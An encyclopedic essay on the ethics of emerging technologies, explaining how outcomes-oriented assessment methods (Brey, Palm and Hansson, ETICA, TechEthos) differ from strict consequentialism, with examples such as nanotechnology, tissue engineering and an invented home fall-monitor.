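# Outcomes-oriented ethics of emerging technology and how it differs from strict consequentialism

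## New technologies and the habit of judging them by results

The ethics of emerging technology is a branch of applied ethics whose practitioners assess technologies still in development, such as quantum computers or laboratory-grown human tissue, and try to do so early enough to influence what gets built. Much of their work is asking whom a technology will help, what damage it may do, and how a society may change once most people use it. The philosopher Eline de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, named this approach "outcomes-oriented ethics" to distinguish it from consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. An ethicist can study results closely without believing that nothing else matters, but the approach is easy to confuse with consequentialism because so much public argument about new technology is about results.

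### Emerging and entrenched technology

Philip Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, defines an emerging technology by four features. It is new, meaning that its concepts and techniques do not fit under any existing technology. It is innovative, meaning that it is expected to offer a better solution to some problem. It is still in development, with few or no products on the market. Finally, people expect it to have a large social and economic impact. Brey's examples in 2017 were medical nanotechnology, synthetic biology, the Internet of Things, service robots, augmented reality and smart materials. Such lists go out of date because technologies that succeed are no longer emerging.

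An entrenched technology has been through research, development, production and marketing, and has spread into society. Brey's examples include antibiotics, radio and satellites. People use the products widely and know roughly how they affect the world, and new versions improve on old ones in small steps. Ethicists can therefore study actual products, actual users and recorded effects. For an emerging technology, they can examine current research, but otherwise have only speculative data about products and uses that may never exist.

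Brey's reason for starting early is that fundamental changes become very hard to make once investors have put billions into one version of a technology and society has adopted it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they find out, it is hard to change.

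The motor car is the standard illustration. In the first years of the twentieth century, Britain had few cars and could have regulated them in almost any way it liked. A royal commission looked into the problems they caused, and a leading one was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. No one anticipated smog, or suburbs where people have to drive to buy bread. By the time those effects became plain, people had built roads, houses and workplaces on the assumption that everyone would have a car. This made the effects much harder to fix than the dust, which only required tarring the roads.

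One common response to the dilemma is to design technologies so that people can correct them later. De Jong sees two difficulties with this. First, designers need some idea of what may go wrong to know which parts to keep adjustable, so they still face the problem of ignorance. Second, some harms follow from what a technology fundamentally does. A large quantum computer, for example, might break the encryption that now protects communications, and making the machine adjustable would not entirely remove that risk.

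The difficulty is greatest for what engineers call enabling technologies, which combine with many others and are used in many industries. Brey contrasts them with stand-alone technologies such as the escalator, whose uses are few and fairly obvious. Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, is an enabling technology. It can go into medicines, computer chips, sun creams and weapons, so a question about "the consequences of nanotechnology" has no single answer. Nevertheless, scholars began to notice in debates about nanotechnology how regularly people repeat the same arguments about new technology.

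### Four kinds of moral argument

In 2007 two Dutch scholars, Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, made an inventory of the moral arguments in the nanotechnology debate. They concluded that very few had much to do with nanotechnology. The same arguments had appeared in disputes over biotechnology and stem cells, and they expected to see them again with the next technology. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) applies the same patterns to quantum technology. The inventory contains four kinds of argument, in addition to some general ones about whether anyone can steer technology at all.

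Arguments from consequences support or oppose a technology because of the good or harm it will cause. Their standard is usually the utilitarian one of reducing suffering and increasing happiness, counted across everyone.

Arguments from rights and duties, which philosophers call deontological, concern what people owe one another regardless of the overall benefit or harm. In the clearest case, medical research, a doctor may not subject a patient to a cruel experiment even if it would greatly benefit public health. Such arguments can also support a technology, as when its defenders appeal to a duty to relieve suffering or to each person's right to decide what to use.

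Arguments from justice are about distribution. Critics of nanotechnology feared a "nano-divide" between rich and poor countries. Supporters replied that the benefits would eventually trickle down. Critics answered that the poor might gain a little in absolute terms and still fall further behind.

Arguments about the good life concern what sort of people we want to be and what sort of society is worth living in. In the 2000s, nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam let regular visitors pay with a chip implanted under the skin. The chip was voluntary and it is hard to identify a victim, but one can still question whether this is a desirable way to carry one's identity. Warnings against "playing God" are also arguments of this kind, as is the idea that human beings need a world that sometimes resists them.

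Societies differ in which moral rules they treat as duties for everyone and which they treat as views of the good life. A ban on tampering with nature counts as a duty for everyone where almost all people believe nature has a moral order, but in a secular society with mixed beliefs it looks like one group's idea of how to live.

### How debates about new technology run

According to Swierstra and Rip, debates about new technologies normally open with a promise. In December 2004 Philip Bond, then US Under-Secretary of Commerce, told a workshop at the reinsurance company Swiss Re that nanotechnology could feed the hungry, clean up pollution, and enable the blind to see and the deaf to hear. He argued that trying to halt it would be unethical given these potential benefits. Promises like this come early because researchers need political support and must compete with one another for money. Shelley-Egan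 and De Jong repeat Swierstra and Rip's observation that scientists have to make unreasonably large claims to get the means to do reasonable work.

Supporters' initial promises for a technology largely determine how it is debated. Because they have said that the technology is desirable for its consequences, critics who want to be heard have to argue that it has undesirable ones. They can do this in several ways.

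The most straightforward objection to a new technology is to doubt that it will do what its supporters expect. Some optimists predicted that people would one day learn French by having a chip put in their brain. Sceptics replied that languages are complex and that the translation software of the time made comical mistakes. The engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley had a more technical dispute of this kind, which lasted for years. Drexler envisaged tiny machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. Smalley objected that the "fingers" of any such machine would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms where they were wanted. Drexler did not answer this directly, but tended to point to living cells, which assemble molecules all the time. The US Congress called for an assessment of the idea in its nanotechnology act of 2003.

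Critics may also accept that a technology has benefits but ask whether they outweigh the possible harm, as happened with nanoparticles. Matter at that scale has unusual properties, which make nanoparticles useful and may also make them dangerous. The first warnings came in the late 1990s, based on thin evidence and an analogy with asbestos. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on production, and the debate turned bitter. Supporters at first denied that there was a risk. They then grudgingly agreed to investigate it while production continued, and later took it seriously, partly because they feared how the public would react if the danger proved larger than they had said.

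The deepest objection to a technology is that its promised benefit is not a benefit. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve, giving many deaf people access to sound. To their developers, the benefit seemed too obvious to need defending. But members of the deaf community, who have their own culture and in many countries an officially recognised language, did not agree that deafness was a defect to be cured. Tests can establish how well a child with an implant hears, but not whether a hearing life is better than a life in sign language. The dispute is still about a consequence of the technology, but to settle it people would have to decide what makes a life go well.

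People raise the remaining arguments at points like this. Some object that good overall results do not excuse wronging someone. Others ask who will benefit, or why we should want the technology at all. Such arguments do not always come after those about results. In the dispute over embryonic stem cells, people argued about what we owe to embryos almost from the start. Arguments of this kind came later with nanoparticles, when Greenpeace UK, among others, became uneasy that all the talk was of toxicity and began to ask what the new products were for.

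Swierstra and Rip claim that the discussion then tends to slide back to consequences, without anyone refuting the other arguments. Supporters of a technology treat views about the good life as private beliefs that deserve respect but don't belong in a public decision, so they never have to answer them. Broad worries are reduced to technical ones. Under the European Union's precautionary principle, for example, the authorities need reasonable grounds for concern about adverse effects before they act, and for nanoparticles this came to mean effects on health and the environment. The result is a convenient division of labour in which scientists may continue their work provided they are willing to consider side effects. Even that willingness had limits. When asked how their diagnostic devices might shift responsibilities between doctors and patients, researchers at the electronics company Philips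 answered that others should look into it.

Shelley-Egan and De Jong describe much the same narrowing among ethicists. Early work on the ethics of nanotechnology concentrated on the risks of nanoparticles, and the moral question became whether people were willing to accept those risks. Bodies such as UNESCO and the European Commission began to press for attention to the motives behind the research and to wider matters such as sustainability only towards 2010.

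One explanation for the habit of judging new technologies by results is that results are easier to regulate. A regulator can limit the concentration of particles in factory air, but it is hard to see how one could limit hubris. Officials may therefore focus on consequences because they can regulate them, without holding any theory about what finally matters. So the fact that people mostly argue about results is weak evidence that they think only results count.

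### Why benefits look definite and harms look vague

Supporters and critics of an emerging technology both make forecasts, but the forecasts of benefit tend to look firmer. Swierstra and Rip regard this as almost unavoidable. Developers know whom they are designing for, so a company working on a particle for delivering cancer drugs can say which patients stand to gain and how. Possible harms are usually further away in time or place and fall on people no one can yet identify, such as the staff of a factory that has not been built or the residents of a town downstream of it.

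The burden of proof adds to the imbalance. The law requires drug makers to test for harm before they sell a medicine. In most other fields, developers may proceed until someone shows that harm is likely, so critics must gather evidence about products that do not exist yet.

Almost everyone agrees that hunger and disease are bad, but ideas about happiness differ widely. Supporters of a new technology therefore have good reason to emphasize how it could reduce hunger and disease, as they did for genetically modified crops and again for nanotechnology. A critic who fears that constant monitoring of the body will turn ordinary life into a medical condition has a harder case to make, because that harm is vaguer and more disputed than the benefit of curing a patient.

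A consequence that is easy to describe, such as a chip that teaches French, may still be unlikely. Anyone who weighs results should allow for this, because even a list of benefits and harms drawn up in good faith will probably lean towards the benefits.

### The evidence from tissue engineering

Swierstra and Rip supported their account with well-chosen examples but did not count anything, so other examples might have led to a different conclusion. Tissue engineering offers a partial test because the ethical literature on it is large enough to sort. Researchers in this field combine living cells with a supporting structure and growth factors to make skin, cartilage or bone for transplantation.

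*Ethical Aspects of Tissue Engineering*, a 2008 review by Rob de Vries, Oerlemans and colleagues, covers 203 papers in English that touched on the field's ethics. They found the papers by searching three databases and the field's main journals, and classified them by issue. Embryonic stem cells came up in 140 of the papers and therapeutic cloning in 43. Only 14 raised questions about the distant future, such as whether doctors should use tissue engineering to lengthen life or how it would change our attitude to our bodies.

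A classification by issue does not show how people argue. In 2013, a group that included one of the same authors used Swierstra and Rip's inventory as a template to look for each kind of argument in the discussion of tissue engineering. Among the arguments that dealt directly with the technology, those from consequences were by far the most prominent. Many papers also discussed principles, rights and duties, some in favour of the technology and some against it. Justice and some of the arguments about the good life appeared only occasionally. Almost nobody considered that tissue engineering might change our moral views. The discussion of effects focused mostly on quantifiable risks and benefits, and much less on changes in habit or perception.

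The two results seem at first to conflict. Embryonic stem cells dominate the literature, and the objection to using them is largely about the moral status of the embryo, so one would expect duties to dominate as well. Part of the explanation may be that a paper can mention an issue without arguing about it. De Vries and colleagues note that many of their 140 papers were scientific ones, which recorded the moral opposition to embryonic cells as a drawback and then proposed another source. Such papers treat other people's moral principles as a practical disadvantage.

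The 2013 study supports Swierstra and Rip only up to a point. It covers one technology and a debate mainly among experts, and the public might have argued differently. The group also began with a ready-made set of categories, which made it more likely to find arguments that fitted them. The study shows which arguments are common, which has no bearing on whether they are good. The group plainly thought the balance of arguments was wrong, since it used the same inventory to say what a richer debate ought to contain.

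Later reviews do not settle how general the pattern is. *The Ethical Implications of Tissue Engineering for Regenerative Purposes* covers 237 articles published between 2008 and 2021, but it does not repeat the test because it sorts them into ten themes, most of which follow the technology from laboratory to patient. In *Beyond the Organism versus Machine Dichotomy*, Aravind Paleri and Hens (2023) report several kinds of concern about synthetic biology, the design of living organisms with new functions. These include deontological worries about tinkering with life, more consequentialist worries about safety and security, and concerns about justice. Quantum technology looks more like tissue engineering. De Jong finds that writers on the ethics of quantum computing and quantum communication concentrate on possible impacts, even though both technologies are at such an early stage that their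 impacts are very hard to foresee.

### Where the term "outcomes-oriented" comes from

De Jong's *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, is mainly about which kind of ethical question suits which stage of a technology's development. For this, de Jong needed a name for all the methods that look ahead to consequences. Swierstra and Rip had used "consequentialist", but in philosophy that word also stands for a claim about what has value, and the people who carry out such assessments need not accept that claim. Partly for this reason, de Jong called the broader tendency "outcomes-oriented".

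Suppose two ethicists are assessing a factory that will make nanoparticles. Both want to know whether the particles damage the workers' lungs, and both read the same toxicology. One cares because lung disease makes the total outcome worse, and would accept some of it for a large enough gain elsewhere. The other cares because the workers have a right not to be poisoned, and needs the toxicology to find out whether the factory would violate that right. While the evidence is still coming in, their work would look the same. They may disagree sharply once it shows a small amount of harm to the workers and a great benefit to everyone else.

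An outcomes-oriented ethicist mainly examines a technology's possible consequences and leaves open what else may matter. A strict consequentialist holds that only the value of the outcome decides the moral question. Philosophers between these positions give results real weight but accept constraints, such as rights, that rule out some actions even when they would produce better results. De Jong instead contrasts outcomes-oriented ethics with meaning-oriented ethics, whose practitioners set aside predicted results and study the visions, promises and concepts through which people give a technology its significance today.

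## The outcomes-oriented position: what it examines and how

People have to live with what a technology does, whatever its makers intended. A drug that causes cancer in some patients harms them just as much if the company tested it in good faith, and a power station's noise disturbs its neighbours just as much if the planners meant well. An ethicist who studied only the developers' motives would miss most of these people's complaints.

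The Collingridge dilemma is one reason to examine results early. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, takes another from the philosopher Jim Moor, who observed that ethical problems multiply as a technology spreads, because there are more users, more kinds of device and more things to do with them. If Moor is right, the problems increase just as the means of dealing with them run out. De Jong is wary of early forecasts but accepts that the possible damage may sometimes be large enough to justify them. For example, standards bodies began to prepare encryption that can withstand quantum computers while those computers were still at an early stage, and de Jong thinks the severity of a breach may justify starting that early.

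Looking at results also has a practical advantage, at least in a committee whose members hold different moral theories. The two ethicists at the nanoparticle factory could read the same toxicology although they cared about it for different reasons. *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)* (Palm and Hansson, 2006) proposed a method that takes advantage of this. According to *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment* (Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey, 2015), Palm and Hansson deliberately kept the method independent of any moral theory and gave assessors a list of issues to think about.

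This works better for some results than for others. *Threats to Autonomy from Emerging ICTs* (Dainow, 2017) examines how information and communication technologies (ICTs) might reduce people's autonomy, roughly their ability to govern themselves. Suppose a program reads someone's emotions and makes a decision on that person's behalf. Some philosophers hold that autonomy is intact as long as the person would have agreed to the decision, while others hold that any decision made for a person reduces it. They could agree on everything the program did and still disagree about whether it had reduced anyone's autonomy. Lung damage rarely if ever raises this difficulty, but many of the effects that interest ethicists are described in moral terms.

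### Four levels of inquiry

Using artificial intelligence as an example, de Jong distinguishes several levels at which an ethicist can examine results: the implications of design choices, the potential uses, the direct effects of those uses, and the indirect effects on society. De Jong's examples of indirect effects include changes in social dynamics, deskilling and privacy concerns.

The developers of a program that reads X-rays, for example, choose which hospitals' images to train it on, and their choice may make it less accurate on patients elsewhere. A hospital may use the program to check its radiologists' work or to replace some of them. The program affects a patient directly if it misses their tumour. It may also have an indirect effect if most hospitals come to rely on such programs, because young doctors may then never learn to read a scan unaided.

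At each further level, more people's decisions come between the developer and the result, so an indirect effect is usually harder to foresee than a direct one and harder to blame on anyone. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. De Jong counts privacy among the indirect effects, but a camera in a bathroom immediately affects the privacy of whoever is in the bath.

### An invented example: the home monitor

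A hypothetical company is developing a monitor for older people who live alone. Its software analyses video from a camera on the kitchen ceiling and calls for help when it detects a fall. The engineers have to decide where this software will run. They can send the video over the internet to the company's server and analyse it there, or they can put a better processor in the device, analyse the video on the spot, and send out only a short message such as "possible fall, kitchen, 3.10 a.m."

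Sending the video to a server keeps the device cheap and makes the software easy to improve, but it also puts a recording of someone's kitchen outside the house. Processing the video in the device avoids this but makes each monitor more expensive. Before production starts, the engineers and their managers can choose either at little cost. Once they have sold ten thousand monitors with a weak processor, they can move the analysis into the home only by replacing the hardware. The residents cannot make this change, but a large buyer, such as a local council, could insist on processing in the device before signing a contract.

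Where the video is stored largely determines how it can be used. If it is on a server, a daughter could look in on her mother from work, a care agency could check whether its carers arrive on time, an insurer could ask how much the resident moves about, and the company could train other products on the footage. Most of these uses are impossible if the footage never leaves the device. The messages would remain, though, and a son who thinks his mother belongs in a nursing home could use a list of six falls as evidence. The company can restrict uses through its contracts and account settings, the agency through its own rules, and a legislature through a ban. The resident can refuse permission if she understands what she is refusing and nobody pressures her. If the video is on a server, she depends on all of them to keep their promises for years.

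Neither design is better on every direct effect. When an alarm reaches the company's call centre, a nurse who can see the kitchen may notice that the resident is on her knees looking for a slipper. Without a picture, the nurse has to telephone or send someone, and after enough false alarms the resident may unplug the monitor. But a resident who knows that strangers can see her may stop going into the kitchen in her nightdress, or hang a tea towel over the lens. *Beyond checklists*, a study of telecare (medical care at a distance) by Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, mentions similar behaviour among heart patients, some of whom would not use a portable heart-rate device at work or on public transport because they feared its beeps would reveal their condition. A camera would also film the cleaner and the grandchildren, who never agreed to it. At this level the resident, her family and the nurses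 can change a good deal themselves, for instance by moving the camera, and the engineers can help by adding a shutter to the lens.

Suppose that several hundred thousand homes have a monitor. Councils may decide that people with one need fewer visits, and neighbours may stop looking in. Home carers who visit less often may get worse at noticing when somebody has stopped eating, and a person who refuses a monitor may begin to seem irresponsible. All this could happen with either design. An engineer who chose to process the video in the device, out of respect for the residents, might still help cause them to spend more time alone. Redesigning the monitor would do little to prevent these effects, but councils could protect the budget for visits, and legislators could forbid insurers to make monitoring a condition of cover.

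Sorting the results by level shows who can act on them and when, but it does not determine which design the company should choose. An assessor could assign every result to the right level and still not know whether having fewer false alarms justifies making it possible for strangers to see into someone's kitchen.

### Brey's method: forecast first, then evaluate

The four levels indicate where results may occur, but an assessor also needs a way to find them. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, proposed anticipatory technology ethics, a method that relies on forecasts. Brey also considered a more cautious approach, in which ethicists discuss only issues that will arise however a technology develops. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever reactors engineers built. This approach leads to few mistakes but misses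 every issue that depends on particular products and uses. Brey preferred to forecast those issues too, at the risk of getting some wrong.

The analysis takes place at three levels. At the technology level, the ethicist examines a collection of related techniques as a whole, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. At the artifact level, the ethicist examines the things and procedures that people develop from those techniques, such as reactors, bombs, smoke detectors and the irradiation of food. At the application level, the ethicist examines a particular way of using or configuring an artifact, for a given purpose or in a given setting. For the home monitor, the technology is software that recognises human movement in video, the artifact is the monitor, and one application is installing it in the home of someone whose dementia prevents her from agreeing to it. Brey's levels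 do not match de Jong's exactly, because Brey's classify the thing under examination and de Jong's classify its consequences.

A technology or an artifact may raise an ethical issue because of what it is, as when people object that altering genes violates the natural order. It may have a consequence that accompanies nearly every use, like the greenhouse gases from cars. Or one possible use may be so dangerous that people ask whether anyone should develop the technology at all, as they did about nuclear technology because of the bomb. At the application level, Brey looks at the purpose of a use, its side effects for particular users, and the rights and interests of other people it affects. Computer games, for example, may further isolate players who already have few social ties. More general issues are not necessarily more important. Brey thinks that any fundamental objection to nuclear technology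 probably matters less than the specific problem of nuclear weapons.

The work begins with forecasting. Brey would have ethicists ask engineers about the technology itself, since engineers know it best. For artifacts and applications, ethicists should start with existing forecasts and with studies in technology assessment, an older field whose practitioners examine how new technologies affect industry, the environment and society. They should then conduct surveys and round tables with engineers, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Company documents and even science fiction can also supply ideas, as long as someone checks that the ideas are feasible. Ethicists may still have to make some forecasts themselves, because other forecasters will not necessarily consider, for example, which social groups would gain from a new medical test.

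At the identification stage, the ethicist compares the resulting descriptions with moral values and principles. To do this, the ethicist restates each value as a condition that a real situation can meet or fail to meet. Brey, for example, describes information privacy as the right to control access to one's personal information. The condition is that people actually have this control, and the ethicist can investigate whether a particular system is likely to give it to them. A resident whose video is stored on the company's server lacks this control unless the company lets her lock or delete the footage.

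Brey offers a checklist of values under four headings: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. The heading on rights includes freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property, the contents of human rights declarations, and the rights and welfare of animals. Brey concedes that any checklist will leave something out, such as the suggestion that advanced robots should have rights. The ethicist should therefore also read the literature on the technology, and draw on the values of the people involved and on personal moral intuition.

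In the next stage, evaluation, the ethicist judges how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where values conflict. Brey's example is ambient intelligence, in which computers built into people's surroundings might compile profiles of their behaviour. Having established that this raises a privacy issue, the ethicist sets out the arguments for and against permitting such profiling and considers how privacy may conflict with security or well-being. Brey explains how to find such conflicts in much more detail than how to resolve them. The ethicist may then advise designers or policymakers, or work out which responsibilities belong to designers, retailers, government and users.

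### Palm and Hansson's method: a checklist for developers

Palm and Hansson wanted something cheaper, which ethicists could use alongside the developers. In ethical technology assessment (eTA), an ethicist follows a project throughout its life and acts as a sparring partner for the people running it. The ethicist starts from what they already know about the technology, looks for early signs of ethical trouble, and keeps doing so as the project goes on. Palm and Hansson disclaimed any ambition to gaze into a crystal ball. Their checklist, as Nielsen and colleagues report it, covers nine issues:

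1. How information spreads and what people do with it
2. Who gains control, influence or power over whom
3. Changes in social contact
4. Privacy
5. Sustainability
6. Human reproduction
7. Justice, including questions of gender and the position of minorities
8. Relations between countries
9. Effects on human values themselves

Some of these, such as sustainability and the impact on social contact, are plainly outcomes, but others are only partly outcomes or not outcomes at all. A loss of privacy may hurt someone, but a person who reads another's letters may violate a right even if the victim never finds out. Justice is a standard for judging how benefits and burdens fall on different people. Control, influence and power concern what some people can do to others, and one might object to a company being able to look into 100,000 kitchens even if its staff never look. Human reproduction is a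 subject area where people argue about both the health of future children and what we owe to an embryo. The ninth item, a change in human values, is an outcome, but it may alter the standards by which people judge the other eight.

Brey finds the method vague, since Palm and Hansson do not specify what the ethicist needs to learn from developers or how to analyse it. He also thinks the list is too short, because it omits autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice, though the seventh item at least partly covers the last of these. But developers may well accept a nine-item list when they would not commission a full study of the future, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that eTA could be used first to find issues that deserve fuller assessment. In *Ethics and technology assessment*, Hansson (2024), one of eTA's two inventors, still complains that a focus on unrealistic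 scenarios has often impeded the ethics of emerging technologies. He thinks ethicists could learn from technology assessment to consider reasonably plausible developments.

### ETICA: collecting issues from texts

Researchers on the European Union's ETICA project, which ran from 2009 to 2011, tried to cover all emerging ICTs at once. According to Dainow, they counted a technology as emerging if it was on a stable path of development and likely to be in common use by 2030, and as significant if it was likely to have an important influence on society and on how people think of themselves. They found 107 such technologies, including 3-D printing, speech recognition and nanobots. They sorted these into eleven groups, such as robotics, artificial intelligence and cloud computing, by shared characteristics like function and type of user.

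The researchers identified roughly 400 ethical concerns. They took some from government documents, scientific publications and companies' published visions of the future. They found others through bibliometric analysis, the statistical study of publications, by looking for ethical concepts that tended to appear alongside particular technologies in the academic literature. They checked their findings with focus groups and surveys of experts. The project then evaluated and ranked the technologies, as ETICA's *Final Report Summary* explains, and studied how governments and others might deal with the issues.

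This is a good way to cover a lot of ground, but it can find only concerns that somebody has already raised, and it will most easily find those that many people have raised. Brey also objects to the ETICA researchers' assumption that pooling many predictions would give them about as reliable a view of the future as anyone could have. He argues that many of their sources did not use the methods of futures research, and that the researchers should have assessed the predictions critically before relying on them, although they did validate some. Pooling helps if the errors in different texts are unrelated, but it may preserve the bias if many of the texts repeat the promises of the same promoters.

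The researchers concluded that three of the eleven groups raised no ethical threats of their own. They saw cloud computing and the future internet as aids to other technologies, and they thought quantum computing unlikely to affect society for ten to twenty years. The judgement about quantum computing is awkward for anyone who wants ethics to start early. An ethicist who waits for likely results will have little to say while a technology is decades from use, when its developers are most free to change it.

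### What changed when researchers tried Brey's method

TechEthos, a European research project that ran from 2021 to 2023, adopted Brey's method to assess climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. *From speculation to reality* (Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method fell short in several respects. The paper says that foresight exercises should be an integral part of the method and that assessors should take more account of how far ahead they are looking. It also says that Brey relied mainly on experts, whereas the project had to involve the public, and that the analysis dealt mostly with harm. This last criticism is only partly fair. Brey does tell ethicists to look for negative effects on the values in his checklist, but the checklist also has a heading for well-being and the common good.

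The team redrew the levels so that assessors could apply them consistently to very different fields. An assessor now begins with a family of technologies, such as climate engineering, and moves down to a technology within it, such as carbon capture and storage. Below that are individual techniques and specific uses of them, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air at a particular industrial site.

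They also stopped asking which futures were likely because, they argue, any judgement of likelihood raises the question of who made it and on what evidence. They preferred to write several contrasting scenarios, each plausible in the sense of being internally consistent, and to ask which effects different people would find desirable. They also paid attention to stories, since both laypeople and experts often judge a new technology by fitting it into a familiar story, such as the rich getting richer and the poor poorer.

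In the revised method, the assessor describes the technology and its uses, then examines the philosophical questions behind the dispute, for example whether material reality is preferable to virtual reality. The assessor lists values and looks for the stories and unspoken assumptions that influence people's judgements about them. The assessor uses these stories in interviews with the people concerned. Finally, the assessor writes questions for designers, such as whether a virtual reality system will change its users' behaviour and who would profit from the change.

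Umbrello and colleagues base their case for these revisions on their experience in one project. They do not compare the old and new methods on the same technology, and they recommend empirical evaluation as a next step. Leaving out likelihood also makes it harder to set priorities. Burglars could plausibly use footage from the home monitor to learn when a house is empty, and councils could plausibly cut visits. An assessor with limited time needs some reason to consider one before the other, and the probability of each is an obvious candidate.

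### How well the label fits

None of these authors called their work outcomes-oriented. De Jong gave that name to a group of existing methods that includes Brey's, eTA, ETICA and techno-moral scenarios (stories about how a technology and people's morals might change together). De Jong grouped them because their users envisage a future technology and examine what may come of it.

Palm and Hansson's method, eTA, fits this description loosely. Nielsen and colleagues say that it rejects prediction entirely, and their table of aims doesn't credit it with predicting consequences or avoiding harmful ones. Three years earlier, Brey, one of Nielsen's co-authors, had classed it among the methods that use forecasts. Palm and Hansson wanted to detect negative ethical implications early, so they seem to have been interested in results, though only in fairly near ones.

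The rights and principles of justice in the checklists are compatible with the label "outcomes-oriented", because an outcomes-oriented ethicist may hold that things other than consequences matter. The objection that altering genes violates the natural order or the dignity of life is harder to reconcile with the label, because it concerns the act itself, whatever its consequences. An ethicist who applies Brey's method still has to consider it. The same is true of video games with degrading depictions of human beings, which Brey lists among artifacts that raise moral issues. The label therefore fairly describes how these ethicists spend most of their time, but it doesn't reliably indicate which reasons they will accept.

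### The objection to checklists

De Jong's group also includes ethical-constructive technology assessment, which Kiran and colleagues proposed in 2015 as an alternative to Palm and Hansson's checklist. They object that an ethicist who looks only for adverse effects will miss good ones. For example, nurses who care for patients remotely without seeing them cannot jump to conclusions based on age or ethnicity, a benefit that a search for harms would miss. They also object to using one list for every technology and every kind of user. Telecare devices that guide users with beeps, for instance, do not help older people who cannot hear them.

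Their main objection is that a checklist treats technology and society as separate, with the ethicist standing outside and measuring the new technology against fixed principles. Kiran and colleagues believe that technology and morals develop together, because technologies affect how people see the world and what they do in it. Ultrasound images have influenced how parents see their unborn child. A device that advises lung patients how much to exercise also makes them partly responsible for their own treatment. The contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation, which contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. An ethicist who had assessed the pill beforehand by the sexual morality of the time would have used standards that the pill later helped change.

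Kiran and colleagues recommend that ethicists accompany a technology while people design, introduce and use it. The aim is to work out how it could take on a desirable role in society, not to reach a yes or no verdict. Ethicists, designers, users and policymakers first imagine how the technology might alter what people do and how they understand their situation. They then discuss whether these influences are desirable, and designers try to build in the good ones. The discussion should include people who do not use the technology, since it may affect them too. Mobile phones, for example, created an expectation that everyone can be reached at all times, and people without one also feel this pressure. Users have a moral responsibility to take an active part in how a technology shapes their lives, though Kiran and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for patients whose insurer will pay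 only for telecare.

Someone might call this social engineering, since designers would be steering people who have much less power than they do. Kiran and colleagues answer that every technology steers people somehow, so it would be irresponsible for designers to ignore this. That is a good reason for designers to think about their influence, but a weaker one for letting them decide its direction. Including users in the discussion helps only if the designers listen to them.

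The ninth item on Palm and Hansson's checklist is the impact on human values, so it is not quite fair to say that the checklist ignores changes in morality. But it gives no guidance on whether an ethicist who expects values to change should judge by the old ones or the new. Kiran and colleagues do little better. They allow existing ethical theories to inform the discussion, but they also say that nobody can judge a technology from a position outside its influence, and they do not explain what to do when the standards people had before a technology conflict with those they acquire by using it. Their method also seems ill suited to technologies that should be rejected. Nerve gas is one of Brey's examples of a morally problematic artifact, and it would be strange to ask how it might take on a desirable role in society.

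## Strict consequentialism: the view that only results count

An assessor who has listed every effect of the home monitor still needs a way to choose between the two designs. Strict consequentialists hold that the moral standing of an act, rule or policy depends only on the value of its outcomes, so the company should choose between the designs by comparing their outcomes. The resident's rights and the company's promises matter only insofar as they affect how good the outcome is.

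### What the view claims

Douglas Portmore writes in *Consequentialism* that, on the most traditional version of consequentialism, an act is morally permissible if and only if, and ultimately because, no available alternative has a better outcome. "Better" means impersonally better rather than better for the person acting. If two acts tie for best, both are permissible.

The words "ultimately because" make consequentialism a view about what makes acts right as well as about which acts are right. A believer might think that God forbids exactly those acts that fail to produce the most good. She would agree with a consequentialist about every act, but Portmore does not count her as one because she thinks an act is wrong because God forbids it.

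A strict consequentialist needs a theory of the good to determine which outcomes are better than others. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill counted happiness, which they understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. Other consequentialists count the satisfaction of people's preferences, or a longer list of goods that may include knowledge, friendship, freedom and fairness. A strict consequentialist also needs a rule for how good an outcome must be before one may aim for it. The traditional rule is that it must be the best available.

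The view is strict because of its further claim that nothing except outcomes grounds right and wrong. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's article *Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how little this claim settles by itself, using the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but Sinnott-Armstrong sees no reason to deny that it is consequentialist.

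Much therefore depends on what counts as good. If only pleasure and pain count, a company that secretly watches a resident's kitchen does her no harm as long as she never finds out and nobody treats her differently. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), Philip Pettit defends a version that counts more kinds of goods, and argues that many of the goods people care about depend on what others would do if circumstances changed. Someone who helps you move house only because it happens to be convenient gives you help but not friendship. Similarly, people enjoy respect only if they can make certain choices without depending on anyone's goodwill. By this standard, a resident lacks something valuable if the company could look into her kitchen whenever it liked, even if it never does.

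### Choosing when the results are uncertain

Portmore uses a well-known puzzle to show why consequentialists need to address uncertainty. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the water is rising. Carmine can close one of three floodgates. Closing the first saves all hundred if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves ninety wherever they are. Given her evidence, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. They are in fact in shaft A, so closing the first gate would have the best outcome, but we would blame her for gambling on it.

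Many consequentialists conclude that people should go by expected value, which is an average of the possible results weighted by their probability:

EV(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | A) × V(Oᵢ)

A is the option being considered. O₁, O₂ and so on are its possible outcomes, and Oᵢ is any one of them. P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of that outcome if one chooses A, judged on the evidence available at the time. V(Oᵢ) is the value of the outcome according to one's theory of the good. The formula multiplies each probability by the matching value, and Σ means that the results are added up. Carmine's first two gates each have an expected value of 50 lives, and the third has 90.

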